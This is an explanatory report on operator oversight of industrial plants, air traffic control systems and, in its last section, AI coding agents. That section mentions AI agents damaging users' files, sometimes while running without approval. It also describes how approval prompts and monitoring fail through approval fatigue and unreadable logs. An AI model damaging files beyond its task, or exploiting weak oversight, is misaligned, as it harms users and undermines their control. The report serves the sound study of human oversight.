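Designers have to decide what operators will see during an event nobody planned for, whether the plant keeps its relays or installs computers. Ecological interface design shows operators the physical limits on the plant so that they can work out a fault for themselves. Alarm management cuts the number of alarms they have to attend to, which gives them time to think.

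### Familiar, anticipated and unanticipated events

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) classify events by how new they are to operators and to designers. Familiar events happen often, and operators handle them from practice. Anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but designers have prepared a procedure, an automatic response or some other help. Unanticipated events are also rare, and operators have to improvise because designers did not foresee them. For a water company, the morning peak in demand is familiar and a burst main is anticipated. A burst main while a forgotten valve is sending water to the wrong tank may be unanticipated.

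Designers usually choose a set of events and work out what information operators would need to diagnose each one. This method can't cover an event outside the set. Clear labels and a sensible layout are also not enough, because they prevent slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not mistakes, in which operators misunderstand the plant and so intend the wrong action.

Vicente and Rasmussen call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents. The claim comes from Risø, a Danish national laboratory, where researchers reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents. Such a review leaves out surprises that crews handled well, so it doesn't show how dangerous a typical surprise is. Some events that surprise a crew, such as the leak at Three Mile Island, are foreseeable.

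### From purpose to physical form

A plant that is working properly obeys constraints. For example, water doesn't vanish from a sealed tank, and a pump can't deliver more than its capacity. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints. Operators can be sure that a constraint has broken only if they can see every variable in it, and nobody knows in advance which constraint will break. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that an interface should show all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals.

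Designers find those constraints with the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, usually five for a process plant. The table shows the five levels for a tank that supplies a town with water.

| Level | What it describes | In the example | Effect of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying the town without emptying or overflowing the tank | None at first, because the town still gets its water |
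| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Stored water changes by inflow minus outflow | The balance no longer holds |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the plant does | Pumping, storing and delivering water | Storage fails, while pumping and delivery continue |
| Physical function | The components, their capacities and their connections | A pump, a tank, two valves and the pipes between them | The tank wall no longer holds water |
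| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | A steel tank behind the pump house | Water collects on the ground behind the pump house |

An operator can move up the table to learn why something matters, or down to learn how the plant does it. This narrows the search for a fault. For example, someone repairing a television can first work out that the power supply has failed, then examine only the components that serve it. A list of parts grouped by location would help less, because neighbouring parts may do different jobs.

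Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which researchers matched the reasoning of chess players, programmers, repair technicians and nuclear operators to levels like these. They usually started near the top and worked down. But researchers who already have a hierarchy in mind can probably fit many kinds of reasoning to it. A better test is whether displays designed this way help people find faults.

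### A leak without a leak alarm

Suppose the tank receives 50 kilograms of water a second and delivers 40. The stored water should increase by 10 kilograms a second, or 600 a minute. Then a crack opens and 3 kilograms a second escape, so the stored water increases by only 420 kilograms a minute. On a conventional screen, both flows look normal and the level is within its limits and still rising, so no alarm sounds.

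An ecological display for a water tank could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows how fast the stored water should be changing, and a marker beside it shows how fast it is actually changing. A leak appears as a gap between the line and the marker. Designers don't need to foresee the cause, because a crack, an open drain or an unrecorded pipe would produce the same gap.

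A faulty flow meter would do the same, so operators still have to find out what is wrong. Measurement errors can also mask small leaks. If each flow meter may be off by 1%, their errors could add up to 0.9 kilograms a second, not counting any error in the level measurement. The display also needs the right instruments, and at Buncefield a designer would first have had to add the missing flow readings.

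Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to do as much as possible by eye, so the display does not just print "3 kg/s missing". They distinguish practised movements (skill-based behaviour), learned responses to familiar cues (rule-based) and reasoning from an understanding of the system (knowledge-based). Reasoning is slower and more prone to error, so an interface should not make operators reason when the task doesn't require it, but it should still support reasoning for the events that do.

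Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people estimated sizes either by looking or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against applying this result to every task. It applies well to the tank, because an operator who only needs to notice a gap can tolerate a small error much better than a large one.

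The same display can help operators correct their own errors. Rasmussen and Vicente argued in *Coping with human errors through system design* that training and better interfaces cannot remove errors entirely, partly because errors come from the way people learn. An operator who opens the wrong valve should therefore be able to see the effect quickly and undo it. But operators can overlook or misread information on the screen, as pilots did when they looked at the autopilot's mode without working out what it meant.

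### Testing the displays

The method was first tested on DURESS, a simulated process in which people supply heated water from two reservoirs. Vicente's thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, notes that nobody had yet compared an interface based on the full hierarchy with another type. In the DURESS experiments, one display showed the components and their settings, and the other added the balances of mass and energy. People generally diagnosed faults better with the balances. In a later study, six people ran DURESS almost daily for six months, three with each display, and the balances again helped with faults. But one unusually able person can change the result in groups of three, and DURESS is far smaller than a power station.

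The most relevant nuclear experiment, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), tested six licensed crews on a full simulator of a working boiling water reactor. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

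Each crew trained for about seven hours, then worked through six scenarios with three kinds of display:

- Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- Advanced displays added small trend charts and some graphics to the same diagrams.
- Ecological displays showed balances and other constraints.

Plant procedures could resolve only three of the six scenarios. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert scored the operators against a list of desirable actions that process experts had drawn up beforehand.

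The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Lau and colleagues had expected them to help throughout those scenarios. To explain the result, they suggested that dealing with a problem includes a lot of routine work, and that the controls were the same with every display. The displays made no significant difference overall (p = 0.41), but the combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

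An advantage before the first alarm gives operators more time to correct a fault. But with six crews, each combination of display, scenario type and phase had only six scores. The analysis also tested four effects involving the displays. If the displays made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one effect would reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Luck is a less likely explanation because the researchers had predicted a benefit in unforeseen events, although they had not predicted that the benefit would stop at the first alarm.

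The researchers also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found each scenario. Both newer displays appeared to reduce that difficulty, so the adjustment may have removed part of their benefit. The operators had only seven hours of training, which could also have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage against diagrams that the operators already knew.

The team separately analysed situation awareness in the same experiment. The ecological displays again did better than the traditional ones when the crews had no procedure to follow, but not when they had one. This agrees with the first result but doesn't independently confirm it, because it comes from the same crews.

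The events were also unforeseen only in a limited sense, because the researchers had chosen them and experts had written ideal solutions, which is hard to avoid in a simulator. The ecological displays did not cover the reactor itself, and the crews did not try a start-up, shutdown or refuelling. The experiment supports using such displays to monitor a running turbine system, but it is much weaker evidence for redesigning a whole control room around them.

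*Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2015) describes how interest in the method spread to other safety-critical fields. The results there have not always been good. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reviews an experiment in which people using an ecological patient monitor did worse than a control group. Three people using the new monitor missed a case of blood loss that everyone in the control group identified. Eye tracking showed that participants had little interest in some parts of the display, including temperature and fluid management, and the designers removed both.

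Under the theory, if designers can't know which constraint will break, they should keep even the ones that people rarely look at. But a screen that shows everything can make it hard to find what matters now. Designers can use the hierarchy to decide what to include, but it doesn't guarantee that they will display it well.

### What counts as an alarm?

Operators can't study a balance while they are silencing a new alarm every few seconds. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm. Yet *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, describes how engineers add an alarm each time they think of something that could go wrong. Each addition may be sensible, but together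 they can overwhelm the operator.

The usual targets for alarm rates come from the guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2. According to the control-system maker ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage every ten minutes. IChemE's definition of an alarm flood draws on both documents. A flood typically begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

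An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act. EEMUA 191 recommends making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If a third of alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps operators choose what to deal with first. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares these recommendations with the rates in three industries.

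| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Average standing alarms (those still active) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These figures are rough. The institute also gives the power industry's average as eight alarms every ten minutes, but 2,000 a day is about 14 every ten minutes. Still, this inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap between recommended and actual alarm rates.

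A plant can meet the daily target and still fail its operators in an emergency, because 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would satisfy it. Companies therefore also measure alarm floods. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from another maker of control systems, gives a typical target of less than 1% of the time in flood. That still allows up to 88 hours of flooding a year, which may be when operators most need the alarms.

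### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. Lightning had disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to keep part of it running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out, and it eventually overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

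In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, they could do little more than silence the alarms. About 87% of the alarms on the system were high priority, so the priorities did not help much.

The HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A better alarm system would not have corrected those faults. But better information could have changed the operators' decisions, because they had hours to respond, unlike the Spanish dispatchers in the last 22 seconds before the 2025 blackout.

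The screens gave no overview of the process, and the investigators recommended overviews that include mass balances where appropriate. As with the leaking tank, nobody would have needed to predict the valve fault. A mass balance would have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and almost none was leaving, whatever the valve's signal showed.

### Can suppression rules foresee an emergency?

Many alarms matter only in some plant states. When operators stop a pump for maintenance, they already know the flow is low, so the system can hide the low-flow alarm until the pump restarts. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, distinguishes this kind of suppression from filtering. Suppressed alarms disappear from the main displays but remain available on more detailed ones, while filtered alarms become unavailable. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which moves it to a separate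 list.

Engineers can write alarm suppression rules only for states they foresee, so the rules are least reliable in unforeseen events, which cause the most confusion. Suppose a rule hides the low-flow alarm whenever the pump is stopped. This works during maintenance, but if the pump stops because of a fault, the rule hides a useful warning. An engineer can change the rule to hide the alarm only when someone ordered the stop, but that person may have stopped the wrong pump, and the new rule would hide that warning too. A rule can also receive false inputs. Any rule that used the valve signal at Milford Haven would have relied on the wrong valve position.

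Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, a trade article, promises examples of programmes that control floods "under all operating conditions". Engineers can show that a programme coped with a plant's past upsets, but they can't show that it would cope with every upset that might occur. EDF's N4 reactors produced too many alarms even during shutdowns, which EDF knew needed special treatment.

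This objection is strongest against hiding alarms automatically in an emergency. It doesn't apply to alarms that never require action, which engineers can remove without predicting the state of the plant. Engineers can limit the danger of hiding alarms by exempting the most important ones, letting operators easily view hidden ones, and no longer hiding alarms when readings conflict. They can also replay records of past upsets to see which alarms their rules would have hidden.

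Removing too many alarms can reduce operators' situation awareness. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA 191 may require a tenfold cut in alarms, which companies struggle to achieve without this loss. At Buncefield, removing the earlier high-level alarms without watching the supervisors work could have taken away a tool they relied on.

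### Evidence from working plants

EEMUA published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. Research on ecological displays continues, still partly in simulations. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time*, a laboratory study from October 2025, used a simulated plant whose main screen shows the supply of cooling water, the demand for it and the difference between them. Results from such a system can help designers arrange a screen, but they don't show how a trained crew would use that screen over several years.

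Alarm rates are easy to measure in a working plant because the control system already records every alarm. A lower rate shows that operators have fewer interruptions, but not that they diagnose faults better. Ecological displays are harder to evaluate in service because the events they are meant for are rare. Suppose crews with conventional displays notice 60% of such events before the first alarm, and crews with ecological displays notice 80%. Researchers would need about 80 events with each kind of display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each plant has one such event a year, collecting that many would take five years with 16 plants using each kind of display.

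## How are flaws found and fixed once a system is in use?

An air traffic centre can't wait years for proof that a new display works before switching it on. Its managers can limit the harm from remaining flaws by giving the new system authority in stages and keeping the old one ready. They also need feedback from the people who use the new system, and the money and permission to change it.

### Running two systems side by side

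In parallel running, the new system receives live data while operators still work from the old one. Engineers can compare the outputs and look for software crashes, aircraft that fail to appear or wrong altitudes without putting anyone at risk. Live data also exposes the new system to untidy radar data that a simulator may lack. But a difference between the outputs doesn't show which system is wrong, and two systems that receive the same bad data may both produce the same error.

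Parallel running reveals much less about the interface. Controllers who depend on the old screen have little reason to study the new one, so they may not notice that a menu covers an aircraft they need to see. They can also ignore the new system's false alarms. If they have to enter every command twice, the extra work they complain about may come from the trial rather than the design. And if they don't take an action the new system recommends, they can't learn how it would have turned out.

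The next step is to let operators rely on the new system for short periods at one quiet site. This exposes awkward commands and confusing alerts, but light traffic can hide other faults. Among eight aircraft there are 28 pairs whose paths might cross, and among 24 there are 276. A fault that occurs when two symbols overlap could therefore be about ten times as common in the busier airspace, where the controller also has less time to correct it.

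One site also provides little statistical evidence. If it runs for 90 days without a critical failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 30 days, by the same 95% bound that applies to failure-free testing. At that rate, 20 sites together would average one failure every day and a half.

Before expanding the system beyond its first site, managers should decide how long that site must run, how much traffic it must handle and which faults engineers must correct. Someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should judge whether the site has met those conditions. Operators also need to be able to return to the old system, which means keeping its data current and its technicians employed. Staff have to test switching back, because a backup may not work when it is needed. When the main line for Newark's radar failed in 2025, the backup line did not take over.

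### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA has struggled with all of these problems since the 1980s. The table gives its early and later estimates for three projects, taken from government audits.

| Project | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System, for all types of air traffic facility | $2.5 billion, complete in 1996 | Up to $7.6 billion, complete as late as 2003 |
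| STARS, for traffic near airports | $940 million, last FAA site in 2005 | $1.4 billion, last FAA site in 2008 |
| ERAM, for high-altitude traffic | $2.1 billion, complete in 2010 | $330 million more, complete in 2014 |

The FAA's Advanced Automation System would have replaced controllers' workstations and computers and merged more than 200 facilities into 23. *Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham, 1998), testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion on the system by May 1994. About $1.5 billion of that paid for work that later projects could not use. In 1994 the FAA cancelled some parts of the system and scaled back others.

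In *Advanced Automation System*, which was also GAO testimony, Li (1994) blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight of the contractor IBM, and the FAA's slowness in deciding what it wanted. Some of the undecided questions were about the interface. Controllers kept each flight's details on paper strips, and the FAA took years to decide on the format of electronic strips and of the screens.

One of the most demanding requirements, unrelated to the screens, was that the system malfunction for no more than three seconds a year. The FAA relaxed this to five minutes for the replacement projects, which was still much stricter than the two hours it allowed for the equipment then in use. It also went back to paper strips.

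Controllers never used the main workstations for live traffic, so it is unknown what flaws live use would have revealed. One part of the project survived as the Display System Replacement, a simpler workstation for high-altitude centres. In 1996 the FAA agreed with the controllers' union to do a human factors evaluation and set up a group to resolve the problems it found. In March 1998 Dillingham reported that the replacement project was on schedule and within budget. The agreement with the union may not be the only reason, because the new workstations also resembled the old ones more closely.

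### Controllers' objections to STARS

The FAA handled the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) differently. In 1996 it hired Raytheon to adapt products developed for controllers in other countries, and it squeezed an estimated 32 months of software development and testing into 25. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), an audit by the US transport department's watchdog, the FAA's own plan had acknowledged that the schedule left no time for human factors design. Controllers helped to write the requirements, but the FAA did not ask controllers from a range of facilities to evaluate the product until about a year after it signed the contract. They and the maintenance technicians had several objections:

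- Windows on the screen had opaque backgrounds that hid any aircraft behind them.
- Changing the brightness took four keystrokes and a trackball, where the old workstation had a knob. Controllers would have to look away from the traffic.
- The old display drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been. STARS drew widely spaced dots.
- The desk had the writing space that the contract required, but only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position.
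- The main and backup maintenance screens signalled faults in different ways.

A former union representative told Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997) that the FAA cared more about the schedule than about human factors.

That December, 14 controllers from 13 facilities spent two days working simulated Boston traffic on prototype workstations. They and seven human factors specialists listed 98 problems. The STARS Human Factors Team's *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System Human Factors Review* (1997) said standard engineering practices could reduce these problems. The team left measurements of safety and efficiency to a later assessment, so its list does not separate harmful features from unfamiliar ones. For example, an opaque window hides aircraft from any controller, but the controllers may have objected to a standard keyboard because they had years of practice on one with its keys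 in alphabetical order.

Mead (2001), in *Efforts to Develop and Deploy the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System*, told Congress that human factors changes accounted for more than $270 million of a $462 million increase in the system's estimated cost. The amount of new software rose from about 120,000 lines to 415,000. In 1997, the only estimate available for a single correction had been $1 million and two months to make the windows transparent.

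Controllers could have found most of these flaws in an afternoon with a prototype, so STARS supports early trials more than it supports learning from use. But it also had software problems that had little to do with the screens. A 2001 test produced more than 500 trouble reports, 112 of them serious enough to affect performance, safety or security, according to Route Fifty's *IG* (2001).

In 1999 the FAA switched to smaller steps. El Paso and Syracuse received the new displays but kept their old computers and most of their old software, so engineers could suspect the displays first if controllers had trouble. In June 2000 the military began using an initial version of the complete system at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where testing exposed a problem with real radars. Technicians align radars to magnetic north, which drifts, so the radars' alignments gradually diverge. As an aircraft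 moved from one radar's coverage to another's, STARS could show it in the wrong place, an error that would not have appeared in a simulator with perfectly aligned radars.

About 100 controllers at Philadelphia began using STARS in November 2002 while the old system ran in parallel. Aviation Today's *FAA's STARS Ready to Shine Bright* (2003) reported that the FAA planned to continue running both systems for three or four months and then keep the old one as a backup.

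### ERAM's first two sites

En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) replaced Host, a system that had evolved over 40 years. The FAA accepted ERAM from its contractor, Lockheed Martin, in 2007 after tests at the agency's technical centre in New Jersey, according to Aviation Today (2012). From then on, the government had to pay to fix any new faults. Li warned of a similar risk in 1994, when the FAA planned to accept part of the Advanced Automation System before it met all its critical requirements.

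The tests had not fully covered ERAM's links with radars and other air traffic systems, or traffic passing through several controllers' areas. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) reports that at the first two sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, ERAM attached flight details to the wrong aircraft and had trouble transferring aircraft between controllers. In one case, when two aircraft at different heights met on the screen, the software added a third that did not exist and set off a conflict alert.

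Controllers saw these errors on their displays, but a better screen layout would not have corrected them. Auditors suspected ERAM's tracking software, which combines radar data to work out where each aircraft is. STARS used the same software and had similar trouble with details detaching from aircraft. The FAA commissioned an outside study of ERAM's tracking only after the auditors pointed out the similarity.

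Each site introduced ERAM in steps. Controllers first ran it for four to eight hours at quiet times, then for 48 hours over a weekend, and later continuously for a week or two. They could return to Host if it failed, and Salt Lake City did so for several hours in November 2011. ERAM had two identical channels, one backing up the other, but sometimes both failed at once or one caused the other to fail. The FAA had planned to remove a separate backup that used different equipment and software, but after these failures it modified that backup so sites could keep it.

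Maintaining Host as a fallback cost about $1.4 million a month, and the technicians who understood it were retiring. But the FAA was spending more than ten times as much, nearly $16 million a month, on correcting ERAM in the first half of 2011.

The FAA was less careful about when to expand. Its independent assessment team found 17 hazards and concluded in early 2011 that ERAM was not ready for other sites. The agency declared it ready anyway. That April, it cancelled plans to start at three new sites after working groups of FAA staff and controllers called for a halt. FAA officials and the union then agreed on 117 issues to address before expanding. Later that year, a test of an emergency correction exposed a critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year, although two sites had been using ERAM full time.

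Auditors put most of the blame on management. The FAA had expected to equip all 20 sites in little more than a year. It had also let controllers expect ERAM to be a copy of Host, but ERAM looked and worked differently. Staff routinely kept bad news from senior managers, and some programme officials suppressed it. Introducing a system cautiously does little good if the people who decide when to expand don't hear what staff at the first site have found.

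New managers improved the program. *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that 16 of the 20 sites were using ERAM at least part of the time by 2013. The FAA finished installing it in March 2015, but *Audit Reports*, a federal list of audits, mentions further system failures after that.

### Who reports flaws, and what protects them?

Many flaws cause confusion without causing a failure that auditors would notice. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on its way into Washington Dulles airport and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn those of other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of this accident.

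Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing their reports. The FAA may not use the reports to penalise anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, the person who committed it can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they reported it within ten days, it was accidental, and they have had no other violation in the past five years.

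NASA's analysts read the reports and may call the sender for details. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA, the manufacturer or whoever else could correct it, but they can't order a change. A manufacturer that agrees there is a design problem can develop a fix and recommend it to airlines. The FAA can require the fix if the aircraft is unsafe without it. A warning can get lost at any of these steps, as the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum did before the Three Mile Island accident.

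Nuclear reporting depends more on legal duties. The owner of a US plant has to notify the NRC of certain events within one, four or eight hours, and usually sends a written report within 60 days. These reports are public and name the plant. The law protects employees from retaliation for raising safety concerns, but reporting an event doesn't exempt the owner from penalties. The owner investigates the cause and decides whether to change the equipment, the procedure or the training. The NRC can warn other plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, confidentially shares more detailed accounts among its members.

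Compulsory reports tend to miss displays that merely annoy or slow operators. Koskinen and colleagues, who surveyed the Finnish operators, noted that people don't necessarily volunteer such opinions unless someone encourages them to.

### Why counts of reports are not rates

The expected number of reports is the number of flights, times the chance of a problem on each flight, times the chance that someone reports it. Suppose a display misleads pilots on one flight in 1,000, and they report a tenth of these cases. In 100,000 flights, NASA would receive about ten reports. If publicity raised the share that pilots report to 40%, it would receive about 40, although the display is no worse. If the manufacturer also changed the display so that it misled pilots half as often, NASA would receive about 20 reports, still twice the original number.

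To estimate how often a problem occurs, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on who chooses to report, such as observations of ordinary flights selected at random. But engineers don't always need that estimate, because one clear report of a symbol that means the opposite of what it appears to mean is enough reason to check the design.

### The cost of changing an approved system

Correcting an approved design requires new evidence. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a changed cockpit still meets the certification rules. The owner of a US nuclear plant can make many changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but not those that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. These checks prevent careless changes, but they also make it tempting to save small improvements for a larger upgrade, or to tell operators to be careful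 instead of fixing the design.

Operators then have to learn the new version. Mead expected STARS to require more than 20,000 weeks of training, including seven weeks for each of about 1,500 technicians and a week for each of more than 10,000 controllers. Training that many controllers on a revised screen for even one day would take 10,000 working days, and colleagues would have to cover their shifts.

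Sites also differ. When the FAA reviewed the old software at four facilities, it found functions that local staff had programmed for themselves. If controllers still used them and STARS lacked them, adding them could require almost two more years of testing. Controllers at some ERAM sites said they needed a way to shift airspace between colleagues when the weather or traffic changed. The FAA reclassified this function as an "enhancement" and put it off to save money.

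The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) favoured gradual development with prototypes, partly because this would let a system vary modestly between regions and even sites. These variants would suit controllers better, but engineers would have to test each one whenever they corrected a fault. The council also warned that users' demands can grow during development and disrupt a project.

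Corrections can introduce faults too. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA's new computer system slow during tests*, a Raytheon spokesman said that rewriting the software to satisfy controllers had made STARS slower. Raytheon had an interest in blaming the rewrite, but the explanation is plausible because the rewrite was so large. Staff at the ERAM sites complained that problems came back after engineers had corrected them. The FAA was adding new functions while it repaired the basic ones, and auditors thought this made problems more likely to return.

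If each of ERAM's 117 issues had needed one correction, and each correction had a one in ten chance of introducing a new fault, engineers could have expected about 12 new faults. Releasing corrections in small batches makes it easier to find which one caused a new problem, but each batch needs its own tests. Waiting for a correction is also risky. Until one arrived, ERAM's controllers had to take their attention off the traffic each time they retyped the details of a mislabelled aircraft.

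## How do people oversee AI agents today, and what have they found?

ERAM took years to reach 20 air traffic centres, but a company that sells an AI agent can change within days how most of its customers supervise it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. The AI company Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, which writes and runs software. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from a week later, new sessions on several plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action.

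Approval prompts are one part of an oversight interface, the screens and controls a person uses to supervise an agent. Many agents also show a plan before they start, keep a log of their actions and write a summary at the end. Alerts notify the user when the agent has finished or needs an answer, and a stop control lets the user halt it. Some agents work in a web browser that the user can watch live and take over. *HANSEL* (2026) describes this feature in a research system called Magentic-UI.

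Users can also set rules in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person.

### One bug fix, six chances to step in

Suppose an online shop sometimes sends two receipts for one order, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent adds a check that blocks a receipt if the shop has already sent that customer one that day, so someone who places two orders in one day will now get only one receipt. The shop's automatic tests still pass because no test customer orders twice.

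| Point | What the developer sees | What the developer can change | Is the mistake visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Standing instructions and permission rules | What the agent may do in any task | No |
| Plan | "Check for an earlier receipt before sending" | The approach | No |
| Approval prompts | Commands and edits, one at a time | Whether each goes ahead | Yes, in one edit |
| Work in progress | A scrolling log | Whether the agent continues, and in what direction | Yes, in one entry |
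| Question from the agent | Whatever the agent asks | The answer | Only if the agent asks about it |
| Finished work | Summary, test results and changed lines | Whether to accept, correct or discard it | Yes, in the changed lines |

The developer can change the result at all six points, but the mistake is certain to be on screen at only three of them, each time as one detail among many. It is easiest to prevent at the planning stage, by asking what counts as an earlier receipt, but the developer has to think to ask.

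### Plans get more scrutiny than prompts

Experienced developers put much of their effort into the early stages of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). These developers wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also concentrated on planning, and some had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps in it.

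Anthropic's usage data fit this pattern. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but users wanted to refine them, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught. Developers may also trust an approved plan too much. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, but in the receipt example the code is wrong even though the plan is right.

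An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

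The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. None of the testers was working on their own project, so they had less to lose than most users.

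Some prompts would be hard to judge even for someone fully alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever that script contains. The reports don't include cases where a prompt prevented damage, so they can't show how often prompts work.

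A better prompt might show an action's effect as well as the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experimental screen that links each request to the earlier actions relevant to its consequences.

### Who watches an agent work?

Few of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched their agents closely. The others glanced at the log or noticed when a run was taking unusually long. This may be reasonable for small tasks, which the agent finishes quickly. But some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had given up reading the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it.

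Reading everything that agents write would often be impractical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

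| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise, but step in when necessary instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but interruptions could also become more common without users paying more attention, because users who no longer approve each step have fewer other ways to correct the agent. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

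Claude, an AI model, sorted these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, because it sells models designed for long, unattended work. The counts of approvals and interruptions are still useful, because few outsiders could collect them.

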